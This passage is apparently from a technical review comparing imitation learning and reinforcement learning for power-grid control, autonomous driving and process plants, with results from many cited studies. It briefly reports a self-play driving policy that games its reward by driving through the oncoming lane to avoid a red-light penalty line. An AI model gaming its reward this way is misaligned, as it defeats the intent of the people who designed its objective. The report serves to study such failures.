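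The learned imitation reward in the racing study came from a related method. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's driving from the professionals', and the policy receives a higher reward when the two are hard to tell apart. The reward therefore measures how closely the policy resembles the drivers, not what they want. Ju and colleagues found the reward's weight hard to tune. On track A, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the car's offset from the drivers' line from 0.43 to 0.12 metres but slowed each lap by about 0.4 seconds. Raising it to 1 slowed laps by another 1.8 seconds without bringing the car any closer to the line.

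### Learning from the log without a simulator

If the simulator is poor but the log of the experts' states and actions is good, engineers can compute a reward for every recorded step and train a policy on the log alone. This is called offline reinforcement learning. Unlike with cloning, the policy can learn to handle a morning as one operator did rather than another because the rest of the day went better.

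Many of these methods learn Q(s,a), the return expected after action a in state s. For each recorded step, training moves Q(s,a) towards

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

Taking the maximum favors actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose that 208 actions are possible in the next state, all with a true value of 50, and that the network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will be about 64 on average. It most likely belongs to an action that operators never took in that state, since training on the log corrects only the estimates for actions in the log. In a simulator, the policy would try the action and the estimate would fall. Offline training can't test the action, so the error remains and the update passes it back to earlier states. As a result, the trained policy prefers the actions with the least data.

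Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimates for actions outside the log. As Guillen-Perez sets it out, training minimises the usual prediction error plus

α · ( E[ log Σ exp Q(s,a) ] − E[ Q(s,a_log) ] )

where the sum runs over all actions and a_log is the recorded one. The first term is close to the highest Q in the state. If an untried action has an estimate of 64 and the recorded one has 50, the bracket is about 14, and training reduces it by pushing the first down and the second up. The bracket is also exactly the behaviour cloning loss for a policy whose probabilities are proportional to exp Q(s,a). A large α therefore produces something close to cloning, while a small one leaves the overestimates in place.

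Results depend heavily on the data and the task. Guillen-Perez trained conservative and cloned policies on recorded human driving. On 1,000 unseen scenarios, the conservative policy succeeded 3.2 times as often as the best cloned policy. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of policy on 50,000 steps of human driving in a simulator, but the conservative policy reached its destination in only 9 per cent of test runs and the cloned policy in none. The human demonstrations had a success rate of 97 per cent.

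For a grid company, the conservatism also removes much of the benefit, because a policy that avoids whatever operators haven't tried can't find new remedies. It also learns nothing about outages that never happened. Causes missing from the log can bias the policy too. If operators delayed redispatch only when a neighbour had promised help, and the log omits the promise, the policy can learn that delaying works even without that help.

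### A human who can take over

Li and colleagues also let a person intervene while the policy was learning to drive. HG-DAgger collects such takeovers as demonstrations, and Li and colleagues' method uses the rejected actions as well. When the human overrides the policy, training moves the value of the human's action towards +1 and that of the overridden action towards −1. There is no other reward. For the remaining steps, training passes values backwards in time, multiplying by the discount factor γ at each step, so actions that lead towards a takeover also lose value.

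In principle this addresses a weakness of HG-DAgger. Suppose an operator intervened at 17:00 because the policy had split the wrong substation at 8:00. With γ at 0.99, the −1 would be discounted to about −0.34 when it reached the 8:00 action, 108 steps earlier. Once the policy had learned the operator's correction, the value of the split would rise again. That is reasonable if the correction fully repairs the damage, but the program has no cost with which to check this.

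In a driving simulator, the method reached an 83 per cent success rate on new scenarios after 50,000 training steps, of which the human controlled 14,800. It had about 32 collisions during training. The best ordinary reinforcement learning method reached 77 per cent after a million steps and about 7,400 collisions. HG-DAgger reached 30 per cent with 34,900 human-controlled steps. An earlier method with the same +1 and −1 labels reached 80 per cent, so most of the advantage probably comes from the labels rather than the newer algorithm.

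The team then trained a real vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University, with a person ready to take over. After 80,000 of the planned 100,000 steps, which amount to a little under three hours of driving, the vehicle could complete its training route alone. It also drove a second route, but the paper gives no success rates for either route.

The real vehicle did not need a simulator because a human could prevent each accident in time. An operator may not be able to intervene in time on a grid, where a line can trip between two decisions. Human control would also be slow, since 14,800 five-minute steps would take 51 days. Intervention would be more practical in a simulator, where the program could skip the quiet hours.

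### Improvement and familiarity

Donnot and colleagues gave familiarity as one reason for imitating dispatchers, but a policy can outperform its expert only by sometimes acting differently, which makes it less familiar. Familiarity can also be lost without any gain in performance. Lehna and colleagues' Senior and refined Tutor scored almost the same, but in the one run the researchers examined closely, the two agents diverted power from the busiest substation along different routes. The Tutor relied more on substations 9 and 33, and the Senior on 21 and 23. Someone who had learned to anticipate the Tutor would have had to learn the Senior's behavior from scratch.

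A policy can be easy to follow without copying the expert's choices. Early in one simulated July week, the Senior and the Tutors all had up to three substations away from their original arrangement. But at the start of 13 July, the Senior changed at most two while the Tutors changed three, and the refined Tutor then switched erratically. Lehna and colleagues also had their policies check whether to return substations to the original arrangement whenever the highest loading fell below 0.8. They did this to improve performance, but it also brings the grid back to a layout that operators know.

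Some departures from the demonstrations defeat the purpose of imitation. At two points on the track, a professional driver lifted off the throttle before braking, while the policy of Ju and colleagues stayed on it and gained time. Engineers who want to know how a car suits a human driver may prefer a policy that lifts off as the driver did. The policies were still useful here because, across three car set-ups, they lapped most consistently in one whose predictable handling matched a professional driver's stated preference. That preference comes from one driver, and none of the grid studies included operators' opinions.

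On a grid, reinforcement learning will tend to depart from operators' habits where the simulator predicts the largest gain. This is often in an emergency, when an operator has the least time to work out why an unfamiliar action was recommended. If the model of the operators gives that action a very low probability, the program could flag the action as unusual before anyone carries it out.

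## Measured results on power grids

Most published tests of learned grid policies run in Grid2Op, and many use the scenarios or the score of the L2RPN competitions. The experts that policies imitate in these tests are programs, so the results compare reinforcement learning with copying an algorithm. They give only indirect evidence of how a policy trained on dispatchers' logs would perform.

### The competitions and their score

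RTE held the first L2RPN competition in 2019 on a grid with 14 substations and moved to a much larger one in 2020. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analysed a 2020 competition that drew more than 300 participants. Each entry had to run a simulated grid for 24 weeks, two from each month. A week scored −100 if the grid blacked out at once, 0 if the entry did as well as a program that never acts, 80 if the grid kept running to the end, and up to 100 if the entry also lowered the operating cost. The final score was the average over the weeks.

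Policies with very different records can have the same average score. A policy can score 44 by completing 55 per cent of the weeks and doing no better than inaction in the rest, or by surviving moderately long in all of them. Near zero, a difference of a few time steps could lower an entry's score by up to 20 points. No entry earned any of the top 20 points, so in practice the score measured survival. The leaderboards list only programs, and the scale includes no reference score for a human operator.

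### Learning and search in 2020

The competition had two tracks. In the robustness track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, the entries had to handle mixes of renewable and conventional generation that they hadn't trained on. In both tracks, four of the top five entries used reinforcement learning, and all five simulated candidate actions before choosing one.

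Each top five also included a program that didn't learn but simulated a short list of topology actions. On the adaptability track, such a program came second with 49.32 points, against 51.06 for the winner. On the robustness track, another came fifth with 41.38, against 59.26 for the winner. Learning seems to have helped more when lines were failing, although the teams also differed in skill, computing power and hand-written rules.

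The Huawei team, whose software Lehna and colleagues later rebuilt, reported a score for each stage of its training. The expert program scored between 40 and 45, the network that imitated it scored about 40, and the same network scored close to 50 after reinforcement learning with PPO. This comparison is cleaner than most because the grid and the list of actions stayed the same. But the team gave no score for PPO without the imitation stage, so it isn't clear how much the final score depended on imitation.

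Baidu's winning entry gained about ten points when the team switched, late in the competition, to evolutionary training, which varies the network's parameters at random and keeps the variants that run the grid best. Huawei had gained about as much by moving from imitation to reinforcement learning.

Entries with similar scores also ran the grid in very different ways. Huawei's policy made 173 substation reconfigurations over the test weeks, and more than 80 per cent of its interventions consisted of a single reconfiguration. The third-placed policy scored only two points less but made 296, sometimes up to 15 in a row across as many as seven substations. The score doesn't measure this difference, though an operator who had to approve every step would notice it.

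### Imitation on its own

In these competitions, imitation mostly prepared policies for reinforcement learning. de Jong and colleagues tested the imitators themselves as controllers on the 14-substation grid. They divided the simulated months into days and reset the connections at the start of each one.

The neural network learned from about 196,000 decisions by two rule-based experts, which both act once a line's loading passes 0.97. The greedy expert, like Huawei's Tutor, chooses the action that gives the lowest maximum line loading. The N-1 expert, like the refined Tutor of Lehna and colleagues, also allows for the loss of a line. The N-1 expert made the decisions on the intact grid, but it can't work during an outage, so the greedy expert made the decisions when one of six lines was out.

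The researchers ran the trained network alone and in three combinations with simulation. In the simplest, a program simulates the network's chosen action and cancels it if it would create or worsen an overload. In the other two, an expert also takes over whenever a line is already overloaded.

| Policy | Days completed, full network | Days completed, unplanned outages | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
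| No action | 59.80% | 46.57% | – |
| Greedy expert | 99.73% | 81.79% | 677 ms |
| N-1 expert | 100% | 92.39% | 4,700 ms |
| Imitator alone | 96.27% | 86.33% | 0.6 ms |
| Imitator with a check | 98.95% | 89.62% | 11 ms |
| Imitator, greedy expert in overloads | 99.85% | 93.76% | 33 ms |
| Imitator, N-1 expert in overloads | 99.97% | 95.17% | 93 ms |

On the full network, the imitator alone fails on about one day in 27, which no grid company would accept. The greedy expert fails on about one in 370. The check prevents nearly three quarters of the imitator's failures, and with an expert handling overloads, the imitator matches the experts.

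The imitator's main advantage is speed. Alone, it decides about 8,000 times faster than the N-1 expert, and the two combined are still about 50 times faster. This hardly matters on a grid with 14 substations, because the expert's 4.7 seconds is short compared with a five-minute step. It would matter on the 118-substation grid, where testing 2,030 actions against the loss of each of 186 lines takes about 380,000 load-flow calculations per decision.

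With unplanned outages, the imitator alone scores 86.33 per cent, six points below the pair of experts it learned from. That pair, listed in the row for the N-1 expert, uses the N-1 expert on the intact grid and the greedy expert during outages. The imitator does beat the greedy expert alone, which scores 81.79 per cent. The two combinations of the imitator with an expert that handles overloads also beat the pair of experts, which imitation alone can't explain. De Jong and colleagues suspect that the imitator favours the actions most common in its training data, and that these are common because they work in many states.

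The outages were also fairly mild. They affected the same six lines as in the training data, which were chosen because the greedy expert performs well without them.

The N-1 expert's better record required more switching. Over all the scenarios without outages, it took 51,716 actions, compared with 25,843 for the greedy expert. It acted again immediately after 36 per cent of its actions, while the greedy expert did so after 7.5 per cent. A policy that imitates the N-1 expert will probably keep operators busier.

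The study did not test reinforcement learning, and de Jong and colleagues list that comparison as future work. The imitator's 96.27 per cent can't be compared directly with the 78.6 per cent that a PPO policy achieved on a grid of the same size in the experiments of van der Sar and colleagues, because the first figure counts completed days and the second counts completed four-week scenarios. If every day carried the same independent risk, the PPO policy would complete about 99.1 per cent of days and the imitator about 34 per cent of scenarios, so the PPO policy would rank higher on either measure. Even this comparison isn't fair, because the set-ups differ in other ways, including the daily reset.

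### Why modest accuracy was enough

On the test data, the network's action matched the expert's exactly only 76.4 per cent of the time, but most of the disagreements were harmless. The quadratic bound for imitation would guarantee nothing useful at that error rate, because it is based on the assumption that any disagreement may be a disaster.

De Jong and colleagues examined a sample of 2,500 states and looked up the most similar state for each. If the expert had chosen the same action in both, the network was right 93 per cent of the time, and otherwise only 44 per cent. The errors therefore cluster where the expert chose different actions in similar states, and in many of these states several actions probably work about equally well. The researchers suspect that the experts' simulations used forecasts that the network didn't receive, so the same grid state could lead to different actions.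 An operator's log that omits a telephone call presents the same difficulty, but an engineer could add the missing forecasts to the network's input.

Errors were also concentrated in unusual topologies. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025), a follow-up using the same data, found that the same kind of network was right 94.5 per cent of the time when no substations were split, but only 61.3 per cent when one or more were. The paper adds that a few difficult days can produce a large share of the uncommon states, so a network that gets these states wrong will have poor accuracy but fail only on those few days.

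Accuracy can also overstate how well an imitator performs. One bad action sometimes made the neural network fail a whole day, but accuracy counts that mistake the same as picking the other of two equally good splits. Engineers therefore have to run an imitator to find out whether it is safe.

### When the grid changes

In the follow-up, de Jong and colleagues also tested the policies on networks of lines that were not in the training data. The policies had learned from the full grid and from grids with one of six lines missing. The test grids were missing one of two other lines.

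The researchers compared the plain network with graph neural networks. The usual graph links two objects only if they share a busbar or are the two ends of one line. An element on the first busbar therefore gets no direct information about what is on the second, even though the network must decide whether to move the element there. The researchers fixed this by adding a separate type of link between objects on different busbars of the same substation.

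| Result | Plain network | Graph network with added links |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar networks | 76.6% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy with unfamiliar lines out | 34.7% | 65.1% |
| Days completed, familiar outages | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| Days completed, unfamiliar outages | 83.7% | 88.0% |

On the unfamiliar outages, the plain network's accuracy fell by more than half, but it completed almost as many days as on the familiar ones. The small drop in days completed understates the network's decline, because the unfamiliar outages were easier. Without any action, the grid survived 54 per cent of days with the unfamiliar outages and 47 per cent with the familiar ones, and the greedy expert's completion rate also rose, from 82 to 86 per cent.

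The added links recovered only part of the loss. A graph network trained on the two outages reached 80.7 per cent accuracy and completed 92.7 per cent of the days. With the N-1 expert handling overloads, the gap between the plain and the graph network shrank to about one point, because simulation made up for what the plain network had not learned. Removing one line is a small change compared with adding a substation, which these experiments didn't test.

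### Soft labels on 118 substations

*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* makes the strongest claim for imitation, reporting imitators that outperform both their expert and two policies trained by reinforcement learning. The test used 52 weekly scenarios from the 2022 competition and 20 random seeds, on a 118-substation grid with the electricity mix expected for 2050. All the policies chose from the same 2,030 topology actions. The best imitators used soft labels, which score every action by the maximum loading it leaves, rather than hard labels, which mark only the greedy expert's choice.

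| Policy | Mean L2RPN score | Acts above a line loading of |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy expert | 37.91 | 0.90 |
| Plain network, hard labels | 37.54 | 0.90 |
| Graph network, hard labels | 38.28 | 0.90 |
| Plain network, soft labels | 40.73 | 0.90 |
| Graph network, soft labels | 43.84 | 0.90 |
| Graph network, soft labels and N-1 simulation | 44.43 | 0.90 |
| Senior (reinforcement learning), corrected | 39.40 | 0.95 |
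| TopoAgent (reinforcement learning and search), corrected | 41.81 | 0.85–0.95 |

The Senior is a version of the policy that Lehna and colleagues developed from Huawei's entry. TopoAgent adds a search that combines actions to reach a network layout already known to be robust. Even the best policy in the table scores well below 80 points. Its median run lasted 1,299 of 2,016 steps, or about four and a half days of the week.

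"Corrected" refers to the fix for a software problem. When a line was disconnected, Grid2Op rejected every reconfiguration of the substations at its two ends, because the actions included assigning the disconnected line to a busbar. The researchers removed this part of the actions for their own policies and for the rivals. The fix raised the Senior's score from 37.13 to 39.40, a larger difference than the 2.0 points between the soft-label graph network and the corrected TopoAgent.

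That lead is also uncertain. Scores varied by three to four points from seed to seed, so with 20 seeds a lead of 2.0 is a little under two standard errors, if the runs are independent. The version with N-1 simulation leads by 2.6 points, which is better evidence, but the paper's significance test compares this version with TopoAgent before the correction. When survival time is summarized by the median in each scenario and then the median across scenarios, the corrected TopoAgent lasted longer than the soft-label graph network without N-1 simulation, at 1,494 steps to 1,479.

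Even if the lead is real, it doesn't show that imitation beats reinforcement learning, because the competing agents also started from imitation, with hard labels and plain networks, before PPO. The plain hard-label imitator is the closest match to the Senior before PPO, and it scored 1.9 points less than the Senior. This suggests that reinforcement learning helped, although the activation thresholds also differ. A policy that acts at a loading of 0.90 has more time to prevent an overload than one that waits for 0.95, and the paper has no run with equal thresholds. It also has no run that continues training the soft-label network with reinforcement learning, which it suggests as future work.

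Every imitator in the table, like Huawei's Senior, only ranks the actions, which a program then simulates in turn. The scores therefore measure the ranking and the simulator together, and a network acting alone might do much worse.

The labels differ more from those in ordinary imitation than the method's name suggests. They come from simulating all 2,030 actions in each state, and the expert's choice affects only which state comes next. The method thus compresses a search program into a network. To apply it to dispatchers' logs, a grid company would have to simulate all the actions the dispatchers didn't take, so the logs would provide little more than a set of realistic grid states.

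The comparison between labels is more convincing because the training data, thresholds and decision rule stayed the same. Soft labels raised the plain network's score by 3.2 points and the graph network's by 5.6. The hard-label networks did about as well as the greedy expert. If the same holds for human experts, it will be hard to train a policy that does better than the people it copies from a log that records only the actions they chose.

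### Voltage control and dispatch

A test of voltage control comes closer to a fair comparison of the two methods. Zhou and colleagues gave the imitator and the reinforcement learning policy the same neural network architecture and ran both on 1,000 test snapshots from the Jiangsu grid in China. They trained the reinforcement learning policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards varied actions during training. The imitator learned from random voltage settings that had worked.

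The imitator left 21 of the 1,000 test cases unsolved and the reinforcement learning policy left 22. This is effectively a tie, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that imitation performs better. Each policy solved its remaining cases in one step. Random settings eventually solved all but 13 cases, but took about 12 attempts on average.

The imitator was easier to train. It needed only three passes over its data, while reinforcement learning worked only with a suitable reward. Training failed when there was no bonus for solving a case, and took about 900 steps with a large one. But the task suited imitation unusually well. A case ends as soon as all voltages and flows are within limits, so reinforcement learning has no later consequences of an action to take into account. The test may also have been easy, because the researchers split the snapshots at random, and some test cases may have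 been recorded within minutes of training cases. They also used the test cases to decide when to stop training the imitator.

*Real-time power system dispatch scheme using grid expert strategy-based imitation learning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares the same two approaches on generation dispatch, in which the policy changes the output of power stations. The expert is a set of rules for relieving heavily loaded lines and keeping generation and demand in balance. The neural network learned first by behaviour cloning and then by DAgger.

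On a modified 118-node grid, the imitator trained 14.5 times faster than a soft actor-critic policy. The paper also reports that the imitator computed decisions about 17 times more efficiently and handled overloads better. The training figure excludes the time people spent writing the rules. Reinforcement learning had to find useful actions by random exploration, so the result mainly shows that a good expert saves a lot of computing. A reinforcement learning policy that started from the same expert might also have saved much of the training time.

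### Looking several actions ahead

The greedy expert considers only the next step, whereas tree search considers sequences of actions. A policy built on tree search won the 2022 competition. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) studied this approach on the 14-substation grid by adapting AlphaZero, a method known from board games that combines tree search with a neural network.

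The search starts when a line loading passes a threshold, 0.98 in their basic set-up. The current state is the root of a tree, and each branch is an action. The simulator runs the grid forward after an action until the loading becomes critical again, and the state at that point becomes a new node. To decide which branch to explore next, the program picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

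Here Q is the average reward found so far after the action, P is the probability the network assigns to the action, N is the number of times the search has taken it, and c is a constant. The sum is over all actions b in that state.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 attempts from one state. It has tried split A 80 times. A has a Q of 0.9 and a P of 0.5, so its value is 0.9 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.96. Split B has a Q of 0.7 and a P of 0.1, but the search has tried it only once, so its value is 0.7 + 0.1 × 10/2 = 1.2. The program therefore tries B next. If B's average reward stays at 0.7, its value drops below A's after a few more attempts, and the search returns to A.

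After at most 250 simulations, the program takes the action that leads to the branch where the grid survives longest. This action becomes a training label for the network, which therefore learns by imitating the search. The search can also use the network's probabilities to select which branches to explore. In this design, imitation is one step of reinforcement learning.

| Method | Share of 8,064 steps survived |
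|---|---|
| No action | 10.5% |
| PPO | 40.3% |
| Imitation, then PPO | 51.2% |
| Optimised PPO with hand-written rules | 91.8% |
| Tree search | 92.8% |
| Tree search with a survival reward | 98.4% |

Adding imitation to PPO, with all other settings unchanged, gained 11 points, but an optimised version of PPO with a different reward and supporting rules gained more than 50. A researcher comparing imitation with PPO could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which method is better, depending on the version of PPO used.

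The figures for the last three methods are averages of the best result from each of four training runs, so they are somewhat optimistic. Tree search needed about 40 million training steps, compared with about 100,000 for the optimised PPO. The simplest reward again worked best, giving 1 for every step survived and 0 for a blackout or an illegal action.

Much of the performance seems to come from the search. A variant in which the network gave the search no guidance still kept the grid running for 7,220 steps, compared with 7,250 with the original form of guidance, and it trained faster. Zetto and colleagues suggest that good grid control may depend more on search and physical rules than on the learned policy.

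*A hybrid curriculum learning and tree search approach for network topology control* (Meppelink, Rajaei and Cremer, 2025) trained a policy by imitation and then by PPO, and used it to guide a tree search on a 118-substation grid. The grid survived 30 per cent longer than with standard reinforcement learning, but only 5 per cent longer than with a brute-force search. By these figures, brute force alone kept the grid running about 24 per cent longer than standard reinforcement learning. A simple change, making the search prefer actions close to the overloaded line, increased survival by 15 per cent.

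A tree search needs values for generation and demand at every future step it simulates. A control room has only forecasts of these, so the further ahead the search looks, the more its choice depends on wind and demand forecasts that may be wrong.

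## Measured results in driving, process plants, cooling and fusion

Driving researchers can compare imitating people with training in a simulator, which wasn't possible in the grid experiments. Companies have recorded a great deal of human driving and fast simulators exist, so researchers can train both kinds of policy for the same car on the same roads.

Researchers can test a driving policy in two ways. An open-loop test shows the policy recorded scenes and measures how far its planned path is from the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives a simulated car, and each action changes what it sees next.

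### Self-play against cloned human driving

In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the cars in a simulated scene, so the traffic improves along with the policy. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, used it to train a planner that works from camera images. The training had three stages:

1. A small "teacher" network learned by reinforcement learning over 25 billion steps. Its input was the exact positions of cars and lanes, which is much cheaper to process than images.
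2. A larger "student" network learned from simple rendered images in which cars are boxes and lanes are flat strips. The student drove every car for 150 million steps, and the teacher supplied the right path in the states it reached, as in DAgger.
3. The researchers adapted the part of the student that processes images to real camera pictures, leaving the planning part unchanged.

The student therefore also learns by imitation, but its expert is an algorithm. Rowe and colleagues compared it with planners of the same design trained by behaviour cloning from human drivers. They tested two designs, one that outputs a single path and one that proposes 64 and picks the one it rates highest. The table gives their scores in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with photorealistic reconstructions of real streets.

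| Planner and training | All scenes | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single path, cloned from humans | 20.7 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 25.8 |
| Single path, self-play | 33.2 | 65.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 24.6 |
| 64 paths, cloned from humans | 35.7 | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 |
| 64 paths, cloned, with recovery data | 38.1 | 64.8 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 25.8 |
| 64 paths, self-play | 38.5 | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 |

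Self-play helped the single-path planner a lot, but the better planner gained only 2.8 points, nearly all of them in the medium scenes. According to the paper's text, cloning was ahead only in the extreme scenes, but the paper's table also shows it ahead in the easy ones. Adding simulated examples of recovering from unusual positions brought the cloned planner practically level with self-play, to within 0.4 points.

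In the extreme scenes, other cars try to cause a collision. Rowe and colleagues found that the cloned planner tends to outrun them by driving fast, while the self-play planner gives way and often gets stuck. Over all the scenes, the cloned planner's average speed at collision was 5.27 metres per second, and the self-play planner's was 1.95. The score therefore partly rewards fast driving that few passengers would want.

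A second benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, separates familiar from unfamiliar states by testing the planner first from recorded positions and then from positions shifted away from them. With the 64-path design, the cloned planner scored higher from the recorded positions (80.9 to 77.8), and the self-play planner scored higher from the shifted ones (63.5 to 59.4). This pattern would be expected from distribution shift.

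Rowe and colleagues also trained the single-path planner in their simulator by three methods and tested each version in HUGSIM. Behaviour cloning scored 18.6, DAgger with one student-driven car scored 30.1, and DAgger with self-play scored 33.2. So most of the improvement came from training on the states the student itself reached, and a smaller part came from having the student drive the surrounding traffic.

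In one example from the paper, the car ahead slows to a stop. The cloned planner keeps to a fast, straight path and hits it from behind. The self-play planner brakes, waits until the other car has stopped and then steers around it. Rowe and colleagues say the cloned planner crashed because human logs contain few examples of the dangerous moments before such a stop. They chose this scene to illustrate the difference, so it can't be used to estimate how often such crashes happen.

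### Why prediction error is a poor guide

A planner that makes this mistake can still do very well in an open-loop test. Drivers keep a fairly steady speed most of the time, so a planner that always holds its current speed will be close to the human driver's behavior in most recorded moments.

Suppose planner A ends up 0.2 metres from the human's position in 99 scenes and 2 metres too far forward in the hundredth, which causes a crash. Planner B stays 1 metre further back than the human in all 100 scenes and never hits anything. The average error is about 0.22 metres for A and 1 metre for B, so A scores better on an open-loop test despite the crash.

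Minimizing prediction error also rewards averaging, as with operators' voltage setpoints. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the average path hits it. Li and colleagues' ReCogDrive paper reports that a planner trained by imitation matched human paths closely but still often collided or left the road. Reinforcement learning in a simulator then raised its overall score from 86.8 to 89.6. Its score for staying on the drivable surface rose from 95.1 to 97.8, while its collision score hardly changed.

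Open-loop tests also hide compounding errors. A planner that drifts 10 centimetres to the right every second would soon leave a real road, but in these tests it starts each scene from the recorded position.

### Waymo's comparison of 2022

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the first large comparisons, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco cut into ten-second segments. The study tested four methods: behaviour cloning; a closed-loop form of imitation that practises in the simulator; reinforcement learning with soft actor-critic; and reinforcement learning with the cloning loss added. The reward penalised only coming within a metre of another road user or the edge of the road.

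The table shows results after training on the hardest tenth of the segments. A failure is a collision or leaving the road, and progress is measured against the human driver.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, full test set | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
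| Combination | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combination of imitation and reinforcement learning failed 38 per cent less often than the next best method on the hardest segments, but closed-loop imitation was slightly ahead on the full test set. Reinforcement learning alone covered only 71 per cent of the human's distance because its reward did not encourage progress. The combination was also slower than the human drivers, which may account for some of its safety. Adding a small reward for progress made the combination travel farther without many more failures.

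The simulator disadvantaged policies that drove differently from the humans, because it replayed the other road users from the log and they couldn't react. If the policy braked where the human hadn't, the recorded car behind drove into it. In a sample of failures, Lu and colleagues found that 15 of the combination's 40 were of this kind, compared with 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation. Grid simulators also replay recorded demand, but this matters less there because customers don't change their consumption when an operator splits a busbar. However, a neighbouring grid company might well react.

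### Learning to drive without human data

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, describe a driving policy developed at Apple without any human driving data. The policy learned from 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated self-play. It set new records on three benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

That amounts to more than 3 million kilometres. For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and, from another study, one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. But the simulated cars drove among copies of themselves, which all follow the same conventions, so the figures don't show that the policy is safer than a person.

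A more informative test used a simple car-following program to drive the other cars. Apple's policy was on average 5.87 metres away from the human's recorded position but collided in only 0.43 per cent of scenes. Replaying the human's exact path, which has zero prediction error, led to collisions in 0.61 per cent of scenes, presumably because the other cars no longer behaved as they had when it was recorded.

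Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried an approach similar to Apple's on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy on real roads. They report in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* that their policies scored about 30 on a standard driving benchmark, compared with 93 for Apple's. They used networks a tenth of the size, a single graphics processor and different maps, so the lower score doesn't refute Apple's result, but it does suggest that the result is hard to reproduce.

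Some of the failures came from the reward. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction and penalised cars for crossing it, so the policy learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and found that the policy had done this in about 16 per cent of them. Most of the others arose because the benchmark defines a violation differently from the training simulator.

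Other failures came from the lack of human partners. In 63 scenes, a car on a main road met one from a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but in 59 per cent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. This works as long as every car runs the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

### Adding half an hour of human driving

A small amount of human data can help with this problem. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) cloned a policy from 30 minutes of human driving and penalised a self-play policy for departing from it. They tested the resulting policy among replayed human drivers in 10,000 new scenes.

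| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The penalty cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the policy left the road more often, so the share of scenes it completed without doing either was almost the same, at 96.8 per cent compared with 96.7. The clearer gain was in crash severity. Serious injuries become much more likely when a collision changes a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The share of at-fault collisions above that level was 23 per cent for self-play alone and 2 per cent with the penalty.

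The policy trained by pure self-play drove too fast because the discounted reward for reaching its goal was worth more the sooner it arrived. It finished a scene in 38 steps on average, while the policy with the penalty took 64. A grid policy has no destination, but its reward can contain similar unintended incentives.

The penalty here is D(π_E ‖ π), where π_E is the cloned policy, instead of the D(π ‖ π_E) described earlier. It mainly penalises the policy for neglecting actions that the drivers often took. It is more lenient towards actions they never took, so an overconfident clone is less likely to rule out useful new ones.

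Imitation with 52 days of data produced the most human-like policy, with a realism score of 0.755, compared with 0.725 for self-play with the penalty and 0.680 for pure self-play. Policies trained directly against the replayed drivers were the safest, with at-fault collision rates of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, but they did worse when they met copies of themselves. So some of the differences between methods depend on whether the test traffic resembles the training traffic.

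Self-play may not be essential either. *DriveZero* (2026) compared it with reinforcement learning in which the policy controlled only one car, and found that self-play had no consistent advantage, even though its policies trained for twice as many updates.

### Reinforcement learning from the same logs

Guillen-Perez compared behaviour cloning with conservative Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method. Both policies had the same network design and learned only from recorded scenes. In closed-loop tests, the cloned policy succeeded in 17.3 per cent of scenes and collided in 31.1 per cent, while the reinforcement learning policy succeeded in 54.4 per cent and collided in 4.1 per cent.

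The gap is much larger than in the other studies, perhaps because the cloned policy was weak. It collided in nearly a third of nine-second scenes, while behaviour cloning at Waymo failed in about 4 per cent of ten-second segments. The datasets and simulators differ, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a stronger imitator would probably have narrowed the gap. The result still shows that training with a reward can produce a better policy from a log than copying the logged actions, at least when the reward is carefully designed.

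### Process plants

Running a chemical plant is more like running a grid than driving a car is, because an operator watches the process from a control room and makes occasional adjustments. Plants are also a better place to collect demonstrations because their computers routinely store valve positions and controller settings alongside temperatures, pressures and flows, so engineers don't have to infer the actions from changes in the state.

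The NTT group in Japan developed a plant autopilot that learns from operators' records. The automation company Yokogawa instead trained a controller by reinforcement learning in a plant simulator. In March 2022, Yokogawa and the chemicals company JSR announced that this controller had run part of a distillation process for 35 days in a row. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand because conventional controllers couldn't handle the task.

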